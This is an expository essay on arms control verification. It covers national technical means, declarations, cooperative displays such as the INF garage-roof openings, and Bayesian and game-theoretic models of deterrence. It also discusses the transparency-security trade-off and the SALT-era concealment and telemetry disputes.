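# Cheap, evadable transparency measures and national technical means in arms control

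## What treaty verification consists of

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In the late 1980s, at Washington's request, Soviet crews opened the roofs of garages holding longer-range missiles, which the treaty allowed, so that American satellites could photograph them. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011) explains that this served to deter the Soviet Union from basing banned missiles among permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden banned missiles elsewhere, such as in a forest.

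Verification is the process by which a state assesses whether another state is keeping an arms control agreement, and opening a roof is one small part of it. Specialists use the word loosely. In *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, Ifft (2014) distinguishes monitoring, the gathering of information, from verification, a judgement that political leaders make, but says he will use the two terms interchangeably. Woolf, who analysed nuclear weapons policy for the US Congress, treats verification as the whole process. It starts with the treaty text, which defines what counts as a violation. Monitoring collects data, and analysts use the data to build a picture of the other side's forces. Political leaders then make the compliance judgement, deciding whether that picture amounts to a violation and what to do if it does.

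The distinction matters because officials can disagree about the same data. In 1987 six parts of the US government considered whether Soviet underground explosions had exceeded the limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, recalls that they split three against three. The State Department, the Department of Energy and the CIA saw no probable violation, while the arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Secretary's office saw one. They disagreed about a correction for the geology of the two countries' test sites. President Reagan broke the tie by charging the Soviet Union with a "likely" violation, and his successor withdrew the charge in 1990. Hafemeister, who was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing at the time, believes that politics drove the 1987 finding. He was not a neutral observer,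 but the withdrawal supports his department's view that there was no probable violation.

American procedure partly separates verification from monitoring. The U.S. Code's *Verification of compliance* requires the Secretary of State to report to Congress on how far an agreement can be verified. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), the intelligence community will probably send the Senate its own assessment of what it can monitor. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, point out that the treaties between Washington and Moscow created no independent body to collect data or rule on disputes. Each state judges compliance for itself and takes its complaints to a joint commission.

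### Where the information comes from

National technical means (NTM) are a state's own remote sensors, such as photographic satellites, radars, and receivers that intercept radio signals. The state that collects the data owns it and decides whether to share it. The systems are expensive, but Woolf notes that the United States and Russia would run them with or without a treaty, so using them to check an agreement adds comparatively little cost. Both countries get most of their compliance information from NTM.

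States can hide some military activity from NTM. A roof blocks a camera's view, and a crew that knows a satellite's orbit can move equipment between passes. Engineers can encrypt telemetry, the performance data that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. The American–Soviet agreements of 1972 therefore forbade interference with NTM and concealment that impeded them, but did not define NTM. Krass (1985), in a book for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, found this odd because the treaties defined far more trivial terms in meticulous detail. Neither side had pressed for a definition, and he thought its absence was virtually certain to cause friction.

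Private evidence is also awkward to share, because a photograph that would settle a dispute may reveal how good the camera is. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, seldom uses NTM because it would have to corroborate the intelligence, according to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026).

Declarations, by contrast, cost little to compile and are easy to evade. A declaration is a state's formal statement of what it has and where, and every party to the exchange holds a copy. Mayhew and colleagues warn, however, that detailed, current data on missiles can help an enemy target them. A state evades a declaration by leaving something out. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union declared and destroyed 1,846 missiles. In early 1990, East Germany announced that it was eliminating SS-23s, a type the treaty covered,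 and the United States learned that three Eastern European countries had them. Hafemeister puts the number of undeclared missiles at 72. He adds that American negotiators had never asked about such transfers, partly because they did not want to discuss the Pershing missiles that West Germany owned.

A declaration gives others a number to test. In February 1988 the *New York City Tribune*, in a clipping filed with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988), reported a quarrel inside the Pentagon over the SS-20, the main missile that the INF Treaty banned. Moscow had declared 650 of them, and according to the newspaper's unnamed sources, the Defense Secretary asked the head of military intelligence to lower his own estimate. By contrast, the Moscow Treaty of 2002 let the United States and Russia declare whatever warhead totals they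 chose, with no agreed definition of a counted warhead, and Woolf observes that neither could confirm the other's figure.

Cooperative measures are steps a state agrees to take to make itself easier to observe, such as opening the garage roof. American writers often use the term more broadly to include data exchanges and inspections. SALT II, a 1979 treaty that never entered into force, required similar weapons under different limits, such as bombers with and without nuclear cruise missiles, to differ in ways that NTM could observe. Under START I, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear forces, each side left weapons and the remains of eliminated weapons on display long enough for the other's satellites to record them.

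The display takes some hours of a crew's time and briefly leaves the equipment without cover. The photographs still belong to the observing state, but the observed state knows what it displayed and when, so the two can discuss the event without revealing much about the satellite. Such a measure is evadable in the sense that a state willing to put resources into deception could pass it while violating the agreement, for example by keeping the illegal equipment at another site and putting on a clean display at this one. A clean display is still evidence as long as honest states can produce it more easily than violators can.

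In an on-site inspection, foreign officials visit a site under agreed rules. Under a bilateral treaty, the inspectors work for the other party and report to its government. Multilateral treaties more often use inspectors from an institution. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* counts 99 compliance mechanisms in agreements from 1959 to 2015, 13 of which provide for challenge inspections, which are triggered by suspicion. It finds that institutions are responsible for only 21% of all the mechanisms, but for 9 of those 13.

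Inspections are the most expensive and disruptive of the agreed sources. Mayhew and colleagues name cost as the main reason why the United States and Russia let START I lapse in 2009 and negotiated New START, which had lighter procedures. Inspections can also expose secrets. Krass recounts that in the first years of the nuclear age, the Soviet Union regarded inspection of military activity without disarmament as little better than espionage. Paul Nitze, the Reagan administration's veteran arms negotiator, told the National Press Club in December 1987 that only inspections at any time and place, with no possibility of refusal, would offer hope of a guarantee against a hidden missile. He also said that Washington did not want to give Soviet inspectors that right on American soil.

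The obvious way to evade inspectors is to cheat at sites they may not visit. Even at an agreed site, the host controls access, which is why *An Assessment of the Utility of On Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification*, a Soviet-era study, treats inspection as a supplement to national technical means. Inspection is most useful for resolving ambiguities that satellites have already detected.

Human sources include agents, defectors and officials who talk. They can report what a building is for or what a minister intends, which no sensor can detect. One intelligence service normally holds the information and can rarely share it without exposing the source, who bears much of the risk. A government can defeat such sources by limiting knowledge of a programme to a few people or by feeding the sources false information. No treaty provides for human sources, but the SS-23 episode was somewhat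 similar in that the information came from people who already knew it and no longer had a reason to keep quiet.

### The adequate and effective standards

American governments have assumed that some violations will go undetected. In the 1970s, during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if it was highly confident it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the risk. The Reagan administration rejected that standard as too lax. Its officials believed that the Soviet Union broke provisions even where it gained no military advantage, and that letting this pass was politically damaging. They asked for "effective" verification, which Woolf describes as the ability to also detect lesser violations that might warrant a political response.

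A radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk illustrates the difference. The United States detected its construction in the early 1980s. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed such early-warning radars only on the edge of national territory, facing outward, and this one was deep inland. Podvig and Woolf consider the breach clear but its military significance questionable, because the radar was unsuited to directing missile defences. Under the older standard, failing to detect it would hardly have counted against the treaty. The Reagan administration pressed the case, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation.

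Nitze left out lesser violations when he defined effective verification for the Senate. Hafemeister quotes him as saying that if the other side "moves beyond the limits of the treaty in any militarily significant way", the United States would be able to detect it "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". This is very nearly the standard of the 1970s. Secretary of State James Baker repeated the definition in 1992 and added that verification should also reveal "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate danger. Woolf also finds that the two standards became hard to tell apart once officials were testifying for a treaty they wanted ratified.

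Neither requires a state to catch every violation, and Nitze's Press Club address, reproduced in the CIA file, explains why. Nitze conceded that the Soviet Union might hide an INF missile somewhere. But he argued that it could not test the missile, train troops to use it or maintain bases for it without the United States noticing, and that a force decays without these activities. Woolf adds that a state has to build or alter facilities to conceal weapons, and that concealment can leave it less sure the weapons would work.

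The strength of this argument depends on the type of weapon and the size of the arsenal. Nitze was talking about missiles that need crews and practice, and his argument is weaker for weapons a state could use straight out of storage. The number of hidden warheads that counts as militarily significant also falls as disarmament proceeds. Mayhew and colleagues observe that hiding a tenth of an arsenal matters far less when the total is 4,000 warheads than when it is 100, and that even one or two warheads could matter strategically once every other state had none.

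Critics have also challenged the standards on other grounds. A 2009 article in The Foreign Service Journal argued that a false belief in a treaty's success may leave a country worse off, because the country stops looking for other remedies and the other party is tempted to cheat. Woolf reports that many analysts in the 1970s and 1980s thought detecting violations was irrelevant because the United States would not act on them. Better satellites would not answer this objection, which concerns the government's resolve. The foreword to Krass says that disputes about verification often conceal disputes about whether to have arms control at all.

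### How much verification treaties contain

Treaties differ widely in how much checking they provide for. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100, using a database at Uppsala University. Eight of the results illustrate the spread.

| Agreement | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I (1991) | Cuts in US and Soviet long-range nuclear forces | 58.69 |
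| New START (2010) | Limits on US and Russian long-range nuclear forces | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Ban on US and Soviet missiles of intermediate and shorter range | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Limits on Iran's nuclear programme | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | Unarmed observation flights over members' territory | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Ban on biological weapons | 18.82 |
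| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Ban on military activity in Antarctica | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | Ban on nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.82 |

Each score combines six variables. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access they allow each have a weight of 2.0. Whether inspections start automatically and how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover each have a weight of 1.5. The independence of the inspectors and the provisions on NTM count for less. Wan and colleagues chose these weights themselves, because they thought equal weights would overvalue institutional arrangements that do not directly verify anything. Their online tool lets readers adjust the weights and see how the ranking changes. The work was done in a two-day research sprint in April 2026, so the second decimal place of a score is not very reliable.

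Treaties on high-risk weapons score an average of 13.97 points higher than those on low-risk ones, but danger explains only part of the pattern. The Biological Weapons Convention scores near the bottom because its members never agreed on a verification protocol. Wan and colleagues attribute most of the exceptions to politics. In their account, Washington and Moscow were each able to demand rigorous checks of the other and had equal reason to do so, whereas large groups of states accepted weaker checks, even on equally dangerous weapons.

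The scores are based on provisions as written, and practice can be quite different. In *Verification After the New START Treaty*, Smith (2020), a former staff member of the congressional intelligence committees, calls New START's regime far less effective than START I's, yet their scores differ by less than two points. The INF Treaty scores 53.74 even though its inspections ended in May 2001, eighteen years before the treaty did (The Foreign Service Journal, 2020). The scores also give little weight to NTM provisions, although in Woolf's account satellites and other remote sensors supply most of the information. A rule against hiding from satellites, or a duty to open a roof so that one can see inside, may be much more useful to the monitoring state than its contribution to a treaty's score suggests.

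## Why a measure that can be evaded still gives evidence

American analysts could learn something from an open garage roof even though the Soviet Union might have hidden banned missiles elsewhere. The reasoning has four steps:

1. An observation is evidence of cheating if cheaters produce it more often than compliers do.
2. A cheater finds it harder than a complier to put on a clean display, because the cheater has more to move, cover or explain.
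3. An anomaly in a display should therefore raise the observer's estimate of the chance of cheating, and a clean display should lower it.
4. A state will hold back from a violation if the chance of detection is high enough, given what it stands to lose.

None of these steps requires a display that every cheater fails. In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill (1991) argues that the field's vocabulary obscures this, because officials speak of "detecting" a violation as if the evidence were a yes or a no, when it usually comes in degrees. O'Neill instead uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. The observer multiplies the odds of cheating before the display by the likelihood ratio, which is how often cheaters produce the observed result divided by how often compliers do.

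### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an observer puts the chance that another state is cheating at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A display goes wrong for 5% of compliant states, perhaps because a truck breaks down or a crew opens the wrong roof, and for 30% of cheaters. Since a cheater is six times as likely to produce an anomaly, seeing one raises the odds to 6 to 9, a 40% chance of cheating. A clean display lowers the chance only to about 7.6%, because 70% of cheaters also manage one.

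The table extends the example to six displays, on the assumption that the result of one has no bearing on the next.

| What the observer sees | Share of compliers | Share of cheaters | Chance of cheating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One display, clean | 95% | 70% | 7.6% |
| One display, with an anomaly | 5% | 30% | 40% |
| Six displays, all clean | 74% | 12% | 1.7% |
| Six displays, exactly one anomaly | 23% | 30% | 12.6% |
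| Six displays, exactly two anomalies | 3% | 32% | 54% |

Over six displays, a cheating state shows at least one anomaly 88% of the time, and a compliant state does so 26% of the time. An observer who took any anomaly as proof of cheating would therefore accuse about a quarter of compliant states. Exactly one anomaly in six displays is very weak evidence of cheating, although the same anomaly would be fairly strong evidence if there had been only one display.

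The 88% also depends on the displays being independent, and often they are not. A cheater who has found a way to pass one display will probably use it again. If the banned missiles are in a different region, they will be missing from all six garages. In the extreme case, 30% of cheaters have a hiding method that always fails and 70% have one that always works. Six displays then catch 30% of cheaters, the same as one display. After six clean displays, the chance of cheating is about 9.6%, close to its starting value. This is slightly higher than the 7.6% after one clean display, because honest crews occasionally slip and a cheater with a perfect method never does. An observer can reduce the problem by varying the place, the amount of notice and the type of equipment it asks to see.

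A different kind of source helps more than extra displays. Suppose the observer also intercepts radio traffic, and this catches 40% of cheaters. If the two sources are independent, a cheater escapes both with probability 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, so one display and the intercepts together catch 58%. The intercepts nearly double the 30% caught by one display alone, whereas five extra displays add nothing in the extreme case above. Independence is an assumption here too, and a state that is careful about its garages is probably also careful about its radios.

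A display can also make the intelligence source more productive. Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, modelled what a state might do when inspectors ask to visit a place where it keeps banned weapons. They worked at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In their model, the state can refuse the visit, hide the weapons on site, remove them or hope the inspectors miss them. If it removes them, satellites may detect the movement.

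The same applies to a display on request. A cheater with banned equipment at the named base has a few hours to remove it, and the observer knows which hours to watch. If this raised the detection rate of intercepts from 40% to 55%, the combined rate for the two sources would be about 69%. The benefit disappears if the cheater keeps the equipment far from any place the observer may name, but the cheater then gives up the use of its normal bases.

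Displays also help honest states. A closed shed large enough for a banned missile looks suspicious from orbit even if it doesn't contain one. According to Lippitz and Strait, the INF Treaty's open roofs were meant to prevent such false alarms.

### When cheating stops paying

According to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015), Dresher and Kuhn introduced inspection games in 1962 and 1963 with the monitoring of American–Soviet arms control in mind. In these games, an inspector with limited resources checks on an inspectee who has an incentive to break a rule. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, puts deterrence first among the inspector's aims. If deterrence fails, detecting the violation quickly and with high probability matters.

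Let G be what a state gains from a violation that nobody detects, L what it loses if the other side catches it, and p the chance of that happening. Both G and L are measured against compliance. Cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average, which is positive only when

p < G / (G + L).

With G = 1 and L = 4, cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 20%. The single display in the example catches 30% of cheaters, so it is enough to deter a violation even though a cheater would usually pass it. If the loss were only as large as the gain, the threshold would be 50%. One display would then be too weak, but the display and the intercepts together would still deter a violation because they catch 58% of cheaters.

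An observer need not use every opportunity to check. The other state would cheat if it were never checked, but checking every time would waste many checks on a state that had already decided to comply. In the usual solution, each side acts at random with set probabilities. According to *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector who can commit to such a plan gains a further advantage, because the inspectee will then act legally as long as inspections remain. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership, meaning that the inspector announces its strategy and binds itself to it. In the invented example, the observer would have to request a display on slightly more than two-thirds of occasions to keep the chance of detection above 20%.

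The formula leaves out false alarms, which make compliance less attractive. Lippitz and Strait include them by comparing the average value of evading with the average value of complying, given that the observer may accuse an honest state. On a scale where a successful evasion is worth 1 and a false accusation 0, a state complies when

x(1 − V2) + yV3 > 1.

Here x is the chance that the observer responds to a violation, y is the chance that it leaves a complying state alone, V2 is the value of an evasion that the observer challenges, and V3 is the value of compliance that it accepts. With no false alarms, y is 1 and the condition reduces to the earlier one. Suppose that in the invented example an honest state loses 4 when falsely accused, as much as a cheater loses when rightly accused. A false alarm rate of 5% then raises the detection threshold from 20% to 24%, and the display still deters,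 but a rate of 20% raises the threshold to 36%, and the display no longer deters.

Lippitz and Strait also consider the expense of hiding. They assume that each additional weapon is worth less to a military than the one before, while scattering production among small sites to avoid satellites makes every illegal weapon more expensive. A state may therefore build fewer illegal weapons, or none, even if it expects not to be caught. If hiding reduces the cheater's payoff by 0.5 in the invented example, whether or not it works, the threshold falls from 20% to 10%.

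### What sharing adds to private knowledge

A government may be certain of a violation and still persuade nobody if it keeps its sources secret to stop the other side from closing them off. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, observes that accusations based on intelligence often sound like "just trust us". She cites Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson's finding that states hesitate to reveal a violation when doing so would expose their intelligence capabilities.

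An agreed display lets a government accuse the other side of a violation without revealing secret intelligence. The government can use that intelligence to decide which base to name, then complain in public only about what happened there, for example that the other side agreed to open six roofs but opened four. This is safer than handing the intelligence to an international body. Vaynman notes that commercial satellites can help in a similar way, because a government that finds something with a secret satellite may be able to confirm it with a photograph anyone can buy.

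The United States has often needed such evidence. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, recalls the "Yellow Rain" affair, in which the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia but failed to convince many of its friends. The Clinton administration later failed to persuade critics that a pharmaceutical plant it had bombed in Sudan was making weapons. Roberts thinks such episodes led many allies to see American evidence as chronically unreliable. He adds that they must also have found it more convenient to argue about evidence than to join in penalties. Shared evidence would be harder to argue about, but a government that does not want to act can find other reasons not to.

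Every party can also see a refusal. How strongly it suggests cheating depends on how many compliers would refuse. Suppose, to continue the invented example, that 2% of compliers and 20% of cheaters would refuse to open a roof. A refusal then raises the chance of cheating from 10% to 53%. If the request is instead to search a leader's private offices, and 15% of compliers and 30% of cheaters would refuse, a refusal raises the chance only to 18%. A refusal is therefore more informative when the request is modest, because a complier has little reason to refuse.

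### Reassurance, false alarms and missing responses

One objection is that clean displays will make the observer complacent. A single clean display should move the estimate by less than three percentage points, but politicians may give it more weight than that. Lippitz and Strait describe a case in which satellites detect a banned weapon, inspectors visit and find nothing, and the government then struggles to justify an accusation. In the invented example, a government that acts on its intercepts alone catches 40% of cheaters. If it insists that a display confirm the intercepts, it catches only 12%, which is below the 20% needed for deterrence, so cheating becomes profitable. The objection is correct about a government that treats a clean display as proof of innocence, and such a government would be better off without the display.

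An observer can reduce false alarms by requesting another display after each anomaly and accusing only if both displays are anomalous. It will then accuse 0.25% of compliers, down from 5%, and after two anomalies in a row, the chance of cheating is 80%. But it will catch only 9% of cheaters. O'Neill draws this trade-off as a curve, with the rate of false alarms on one axis and the rate of correct accusations on the other. A government can move along the curve by demanding more or less proof, but shifting the curve requires a better verification system.

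Which point on the curve a government should choose depends on what it believed beforehand and what it fears most. Two officials can read the same anomaly correctly and still disagree because they started with different beliefs. In the invented example, an official who began at 50% ends up at 86% after one anomaly, while one who began at 1% ends up at about 6%.

Reagan's officials wanted verification that left little ambiguity, and O'Neill thinks this was the wrong goal. In his example, a weak test flags 30% of violators and 20% of compliers, and a better one flags 76% and 10%. Because the inspectee knows the test has improved, the rate of cheating falls from 53% to 12%. A flagged violation is then less likely to be real (50%, against 63% with the weak test), but the observer is still much better off because there is so much less cheating. With other numbers in O'Neill's model, a better test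 makes a cautious observer accuse less readily, and cheating rises slightly, from 12.5% to 14.3%. Both results come from models whose players know nearly everything about each other's preferences, so they show only that these outcomes are possible.

Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that the risk of detection would not deter a violator who did not also fear the consequences. He made this argument in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and again in *Foreign Affairs* in *After Detection—What?* (Iklé, 1961). According to Roberts, Iklé had little faith in world opinion, because the public forgets quickly. The injured country might also be unwilling to jeopardise its long-term policies over a violation that had already happened.

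Iklé distinguished restorative military measures, which rebuild the forces the injured country would have had without the treaty, from punitive ones, which go further and leave the violator worse off. He expected restorative measures to deter poorly, and summed up the violator's view of them as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The inspection game leads to the same conclusion. If the only response is restoration, L is close to zero, G / (G + L) is close to 1, and cheating is worthwhile unless detection is practically certain. Deterrence also weakens when a government hesitates to respond. If the observer in the invented example responds to only half of the anomalies it sees, a cheater faces a 15% chance of punishment, and the violation is worthwhile again.

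Roberts points out that by 2001 states had set up permanent bodies to deal with compliance, and the UN Security Council had taken on a role that Iklé hardly anticipated. But treaties with many members brought a new difficulty, because a violation usually threatens only some members. Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's. Sharing evidence lets more governments know about a violation, but it cannot give them a reason to care. Iklé's objection still holds on this point, for expensive inspections as much as for cheap displays.

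### The trade-off between transparency and security

States seldom agree to extensive monitoring, even if more of it would deter more cheating. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain that this is because monitoring that proves a state is complying may also show an enemy how to attack it.

Coe and Vaynman model a state that can arm in secret while another watches. Let λ be the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, τ the chance that the watching state notices an attempt, and S the surplus that a deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war. A cheater loses the benefits of the deal if the attempt succeeds, since the new weapons then become known, or if it fails and the watching state notices. The chance of this loss is λ + τ(1 − λ). A deal can hold if this chance times S, discounted because the loss comes later, is at least as large as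 the temptation to arm.

There is therefore a minimum τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement, below which the watching state cannot trust the deal. There is also a maximum, the security requirement, above which monitoring reveals so much that the watching state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If a state's own intelligence already reaches the minimum, the two sides can make a "closed" deal with no cooperative monitoring. Otherwise they need an "open" deal, which is possible only when the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Monitoring never has to be perfect in this model. Both sides are better off with the deal than without it, so a good chance of detection is enough. However, the model has no false alarms, so it leaves out one of the drawbacks of closer monitoring.

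The great powers agreed to limit their navies in the treaties of the 1920s and 1930s. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the powers trusted their spies and the newspapers to count them. They failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces. Conscripts and civilian aircraft could quickly become soldiers and bombers, so those limits would have required inspections, which Britain opposed. Its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which was relying on a British guarantee.

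Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their most striking case. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded his life. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons and gave too little weight to the possibility that Saddam was protecting himself and his regime.

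Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. This seems too confident, since full access might not have satisfied a government already working to remove Saddam. The recordings are still good evidence that Saddam's fear for his own safety shaped his behaviour. The trade-off also probably doesn't fully explain when states agree. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman argues in the 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* that uncertainty caused by domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

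Vaynman (2021) argues that better sensors do not necessarily ease the trade-off, because they can also be used to collect more intelligence. The effect depends largely on where the sensor is. Satellites collect the same pictures with or without a treaty, so improving them means states can limit more things without letting anyone in. For instruments inside a sensitive site, Vaynman asks for "demonstrable control", meaning that the host can limit what the instrument collects and check that the limit holds. A fixed camera with a known resolution is easy to control in this way, but a human inspector is not, because the host can take away the inspector's notes but cannot stop the inspector from looking around and remembering. Advanced instruments can also be hard to control, since their owner may be unwilling to explain how they work.

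Vaynman also considers whether a technology makes hiding easier. This can hinder an agreement if states use the technology to hide violations, or help if they use it to protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. She expected small satellites to make agreements more likely. She expected drones to help when a state flew them from outside the other's territory, but thought they could hinder agreements that required access. For 3D printing she expected mixed effects. She thought that using AI to analyse monitoring data would make agreements less likely, because states keep their algorithms secret and neither side could tell what the other might infer. This concern has since led to proposals for filtering the data collected in AI monitoring. These were all forecasts, and no treaty yet used any of these technologies for monitoring except satellites.

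Displays are attractive under this account because they raise the chance of detection with little harm to security. A crew can open a roof without letting foreigners into the base, and can first remove anything secret that the treaty does not cover. A display still confirms where some missiles are, and Vaynman thinks this risk cannot be removed when the fact that proves compliance is also the one an attacker needs. But she notes that satellites have already made the location of many bases widely known, so confirming it reveals less than it once did.

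These measures impose little burden but improve detection only slightly, so they are enough only if the observer's own intelligence is already nearly sufficient. They would have suited battleships, although nobody needed them there, but not the armies of the 1920s. The French wanted to know how many trained men Germany could call up, and they could not have learned that from a display of barracks or equipment.

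## SALT and the ABM Treaty: rules against hiding from satellites

Missile silos and large radars, like battleships, are slow to build and hard to hide, so a rival can count them before they are finished. In May 1972, at the end of the first round of SALT, the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements that limited them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles. The Interim Agreement stopped both sides from starting to build new fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can fly more than 5,500 kilometres. Neither agreement gave either side the right to inspect the other, and Mayhew and colleagues note that the two governments verified compliance with both entirely through national technical means.

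### The bargain of 1972

Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) has three clauses:

1. Each party uses its own national technical means, in keeping with generally recognised principles of international law.
2. Neither party interferes with the other's national technical means when they operate in that way.
3. Neither party deliberately conceals things so as to impede verification by those means. Existing ways of building, assembling, converting and overhauling weapons may continue.

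The Interim Agreement, whose text appears in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, contains the same two prohibitions.

Clause 1 recognised satellites as a means of verification. A government that had signed it could hardly object to the other side photographing its missile fields. The clause permitted only methods consistent with international law, which ruled out flying spy planes through another country's airspace without its consent. Clause 2 protected the sensors from interference such as jamming, and Clause 3 dealt with the objects they were meant to observe.

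These duties placed little burden on states because they mostly required them to refrain from certain actions. No state had to admit foreigners, publish figures or redesign a factory, and a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue to do so. The exemption for existing practices also gave observers a baseline. If a state had always built its silos in the open and then put a large tent over one, the other side had grounds to ask why. But a state could still hide a good deal inside buildings that already existed.

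The parties also did not agree on how to tell deliberate concealment from ordinary military secrecy, or on how badly concealment had to impede verification before it became a breach. The clauses did not require either side to make anything easier to see. Satellite photographs could show how many silos a country had, but not how many warheads were on the missile inside each one.

### How SALT II made weapons easier to count

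The warhead problem became pressing in SALT II because the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) set separate limits for missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs). These missiles carry several warheads that can each strike a different target. Each side could have up to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 from 1981. Of these, no more than 820 could be launchers of ICBMs with MIRVs. The negotiators mainly agreed to assume the worst about what satellites could not see.

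| What the observer cannot see | What SALT II told both sides to assume |
|---|---|
| Whether the missile in a silo has MIRVs | It does, if anyone has developed and tested that type of launcher for a missile with MIRVs |
| Which missiles stand in the Soviet fields at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk | All of them have MIRVs |
| How many long-range cruise missiles a bomber carries | The most that any bomber of its type is equipped to carry on one mission |
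| Whether a cruise missile can fly more than 600 kilometres | It can, if one of its type has done so in a test |

Under these rules, a state gained nothing by secretly putting a missile with MIRVs into a silo that already counted as having one. Honest states used up part of their allowance on launchers that held less than the rules assumed, but they did not have to let anyone look inside the launchers.

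Aircraft needed a different approach, because the same airframe can serve as a bomber, a tanker or a patrol plane. SALT II relied on "functionally related observable differences", features that satellites can verify and that show whether an aircraft can do a heavy bomber's job. A painted stripe would not have been enough, because it does not affect what the aircraft can do. The Soviet Union agreed to add such differences to 31 Myasishchev tankers within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

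The negotiators were more lenient with existing bomber types such as the B-52. They accepted any externally observable difference between aircraft with cruise missiles and those without, although a cheater could fake such a difference more easily. The treaty also exempted the Soviet Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine aircraft, by name and required no difference for it.

SALT II tightened the concealment clause by banning shelters over ICBM silos if they impeded verification. It also set up an agreed database of each side's weapons in ten categories, which the parties were to update at regular meetings. START I later added displays of missiles and bombers on request. A 2025 proposal uses SALT II as one of its models.

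### The telemetry dispute

Photographs could not show everything about a missile. SALT II let each side test and deploy one new type of light ICBM. A missile counted as new if it differed from existing ones in number of stages or type of propellant, or by more than 5% in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. Throw-weight is the weight of the warheads, the devices that aim and release them, and the decoys.

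Telemetry helps analysts estimate a missile's weight because it includes readings such as acceleration. An eavesdropper who knows an engine's thrust and the missile's acceleration can work out the mass that the engine is pushing, after allowing for gravity and drag. Repeating the calculation as each stage drops away gives an estimate of the throw-weight. Encryption hides these readings and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, could prevent American analysts from telling a banned new missile from a permitted modification of an old one.

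SALT II allowed each side to transmit its telemetry by any method, including encryption, but banned "deliberate denial of telemetric information" whenever this impeded verification.

In January 1984, President Reagan told Congress that Soviet encryption broke this rule. His report, reproduced by the Reagan Library (1984), gave the SS-X-25 missile as an example. The Soviet Union had declared the SS-X-24 its one new type of missile and argued that the SS-X-25 was not a prohibited new type. Washington judged the SS-X-25 a "probable" violation but admitted that the evidence was somewhat ambiguous.

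The report added that the SS-X-25 would break another rule even if Moscow was right. The warhead of an existing type of single-warhead missile had to make up at least half the throw-weight, so that its owner could not quickly convert the missile to carry several warheads. The finding that the SS-X-25's warhead was too light rested on the only test for which the United States had data. *Violating SALT*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, says that more than 90% of the missile's test data was encrypted. The paper was part of a campaign against Soviet conduct, so the figure needs some caution.

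The wording let each government claim it was right. A Soviet official could cite the permission to encrypt and argue that American radars, plus whatever the missile still broadcast unencrypted, were enough to check the limits. An American official could reply that any missing measurement of weight impeded verification. The treaty did not list which measurements had to stay readable. To prove its case, the United States would have had to name the channels it needed, which might have revealed the ones it could intercept.

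Encryption was also fairly weak evidence that the missile itself broke the rules. Even a state with a legal missile has good reason to hide its performance from an enemy, so both compliant and cheating states may encrypt. The charge of impeding verification was stronger, because the treaty limited weight, which the United States was having trouble measuring.

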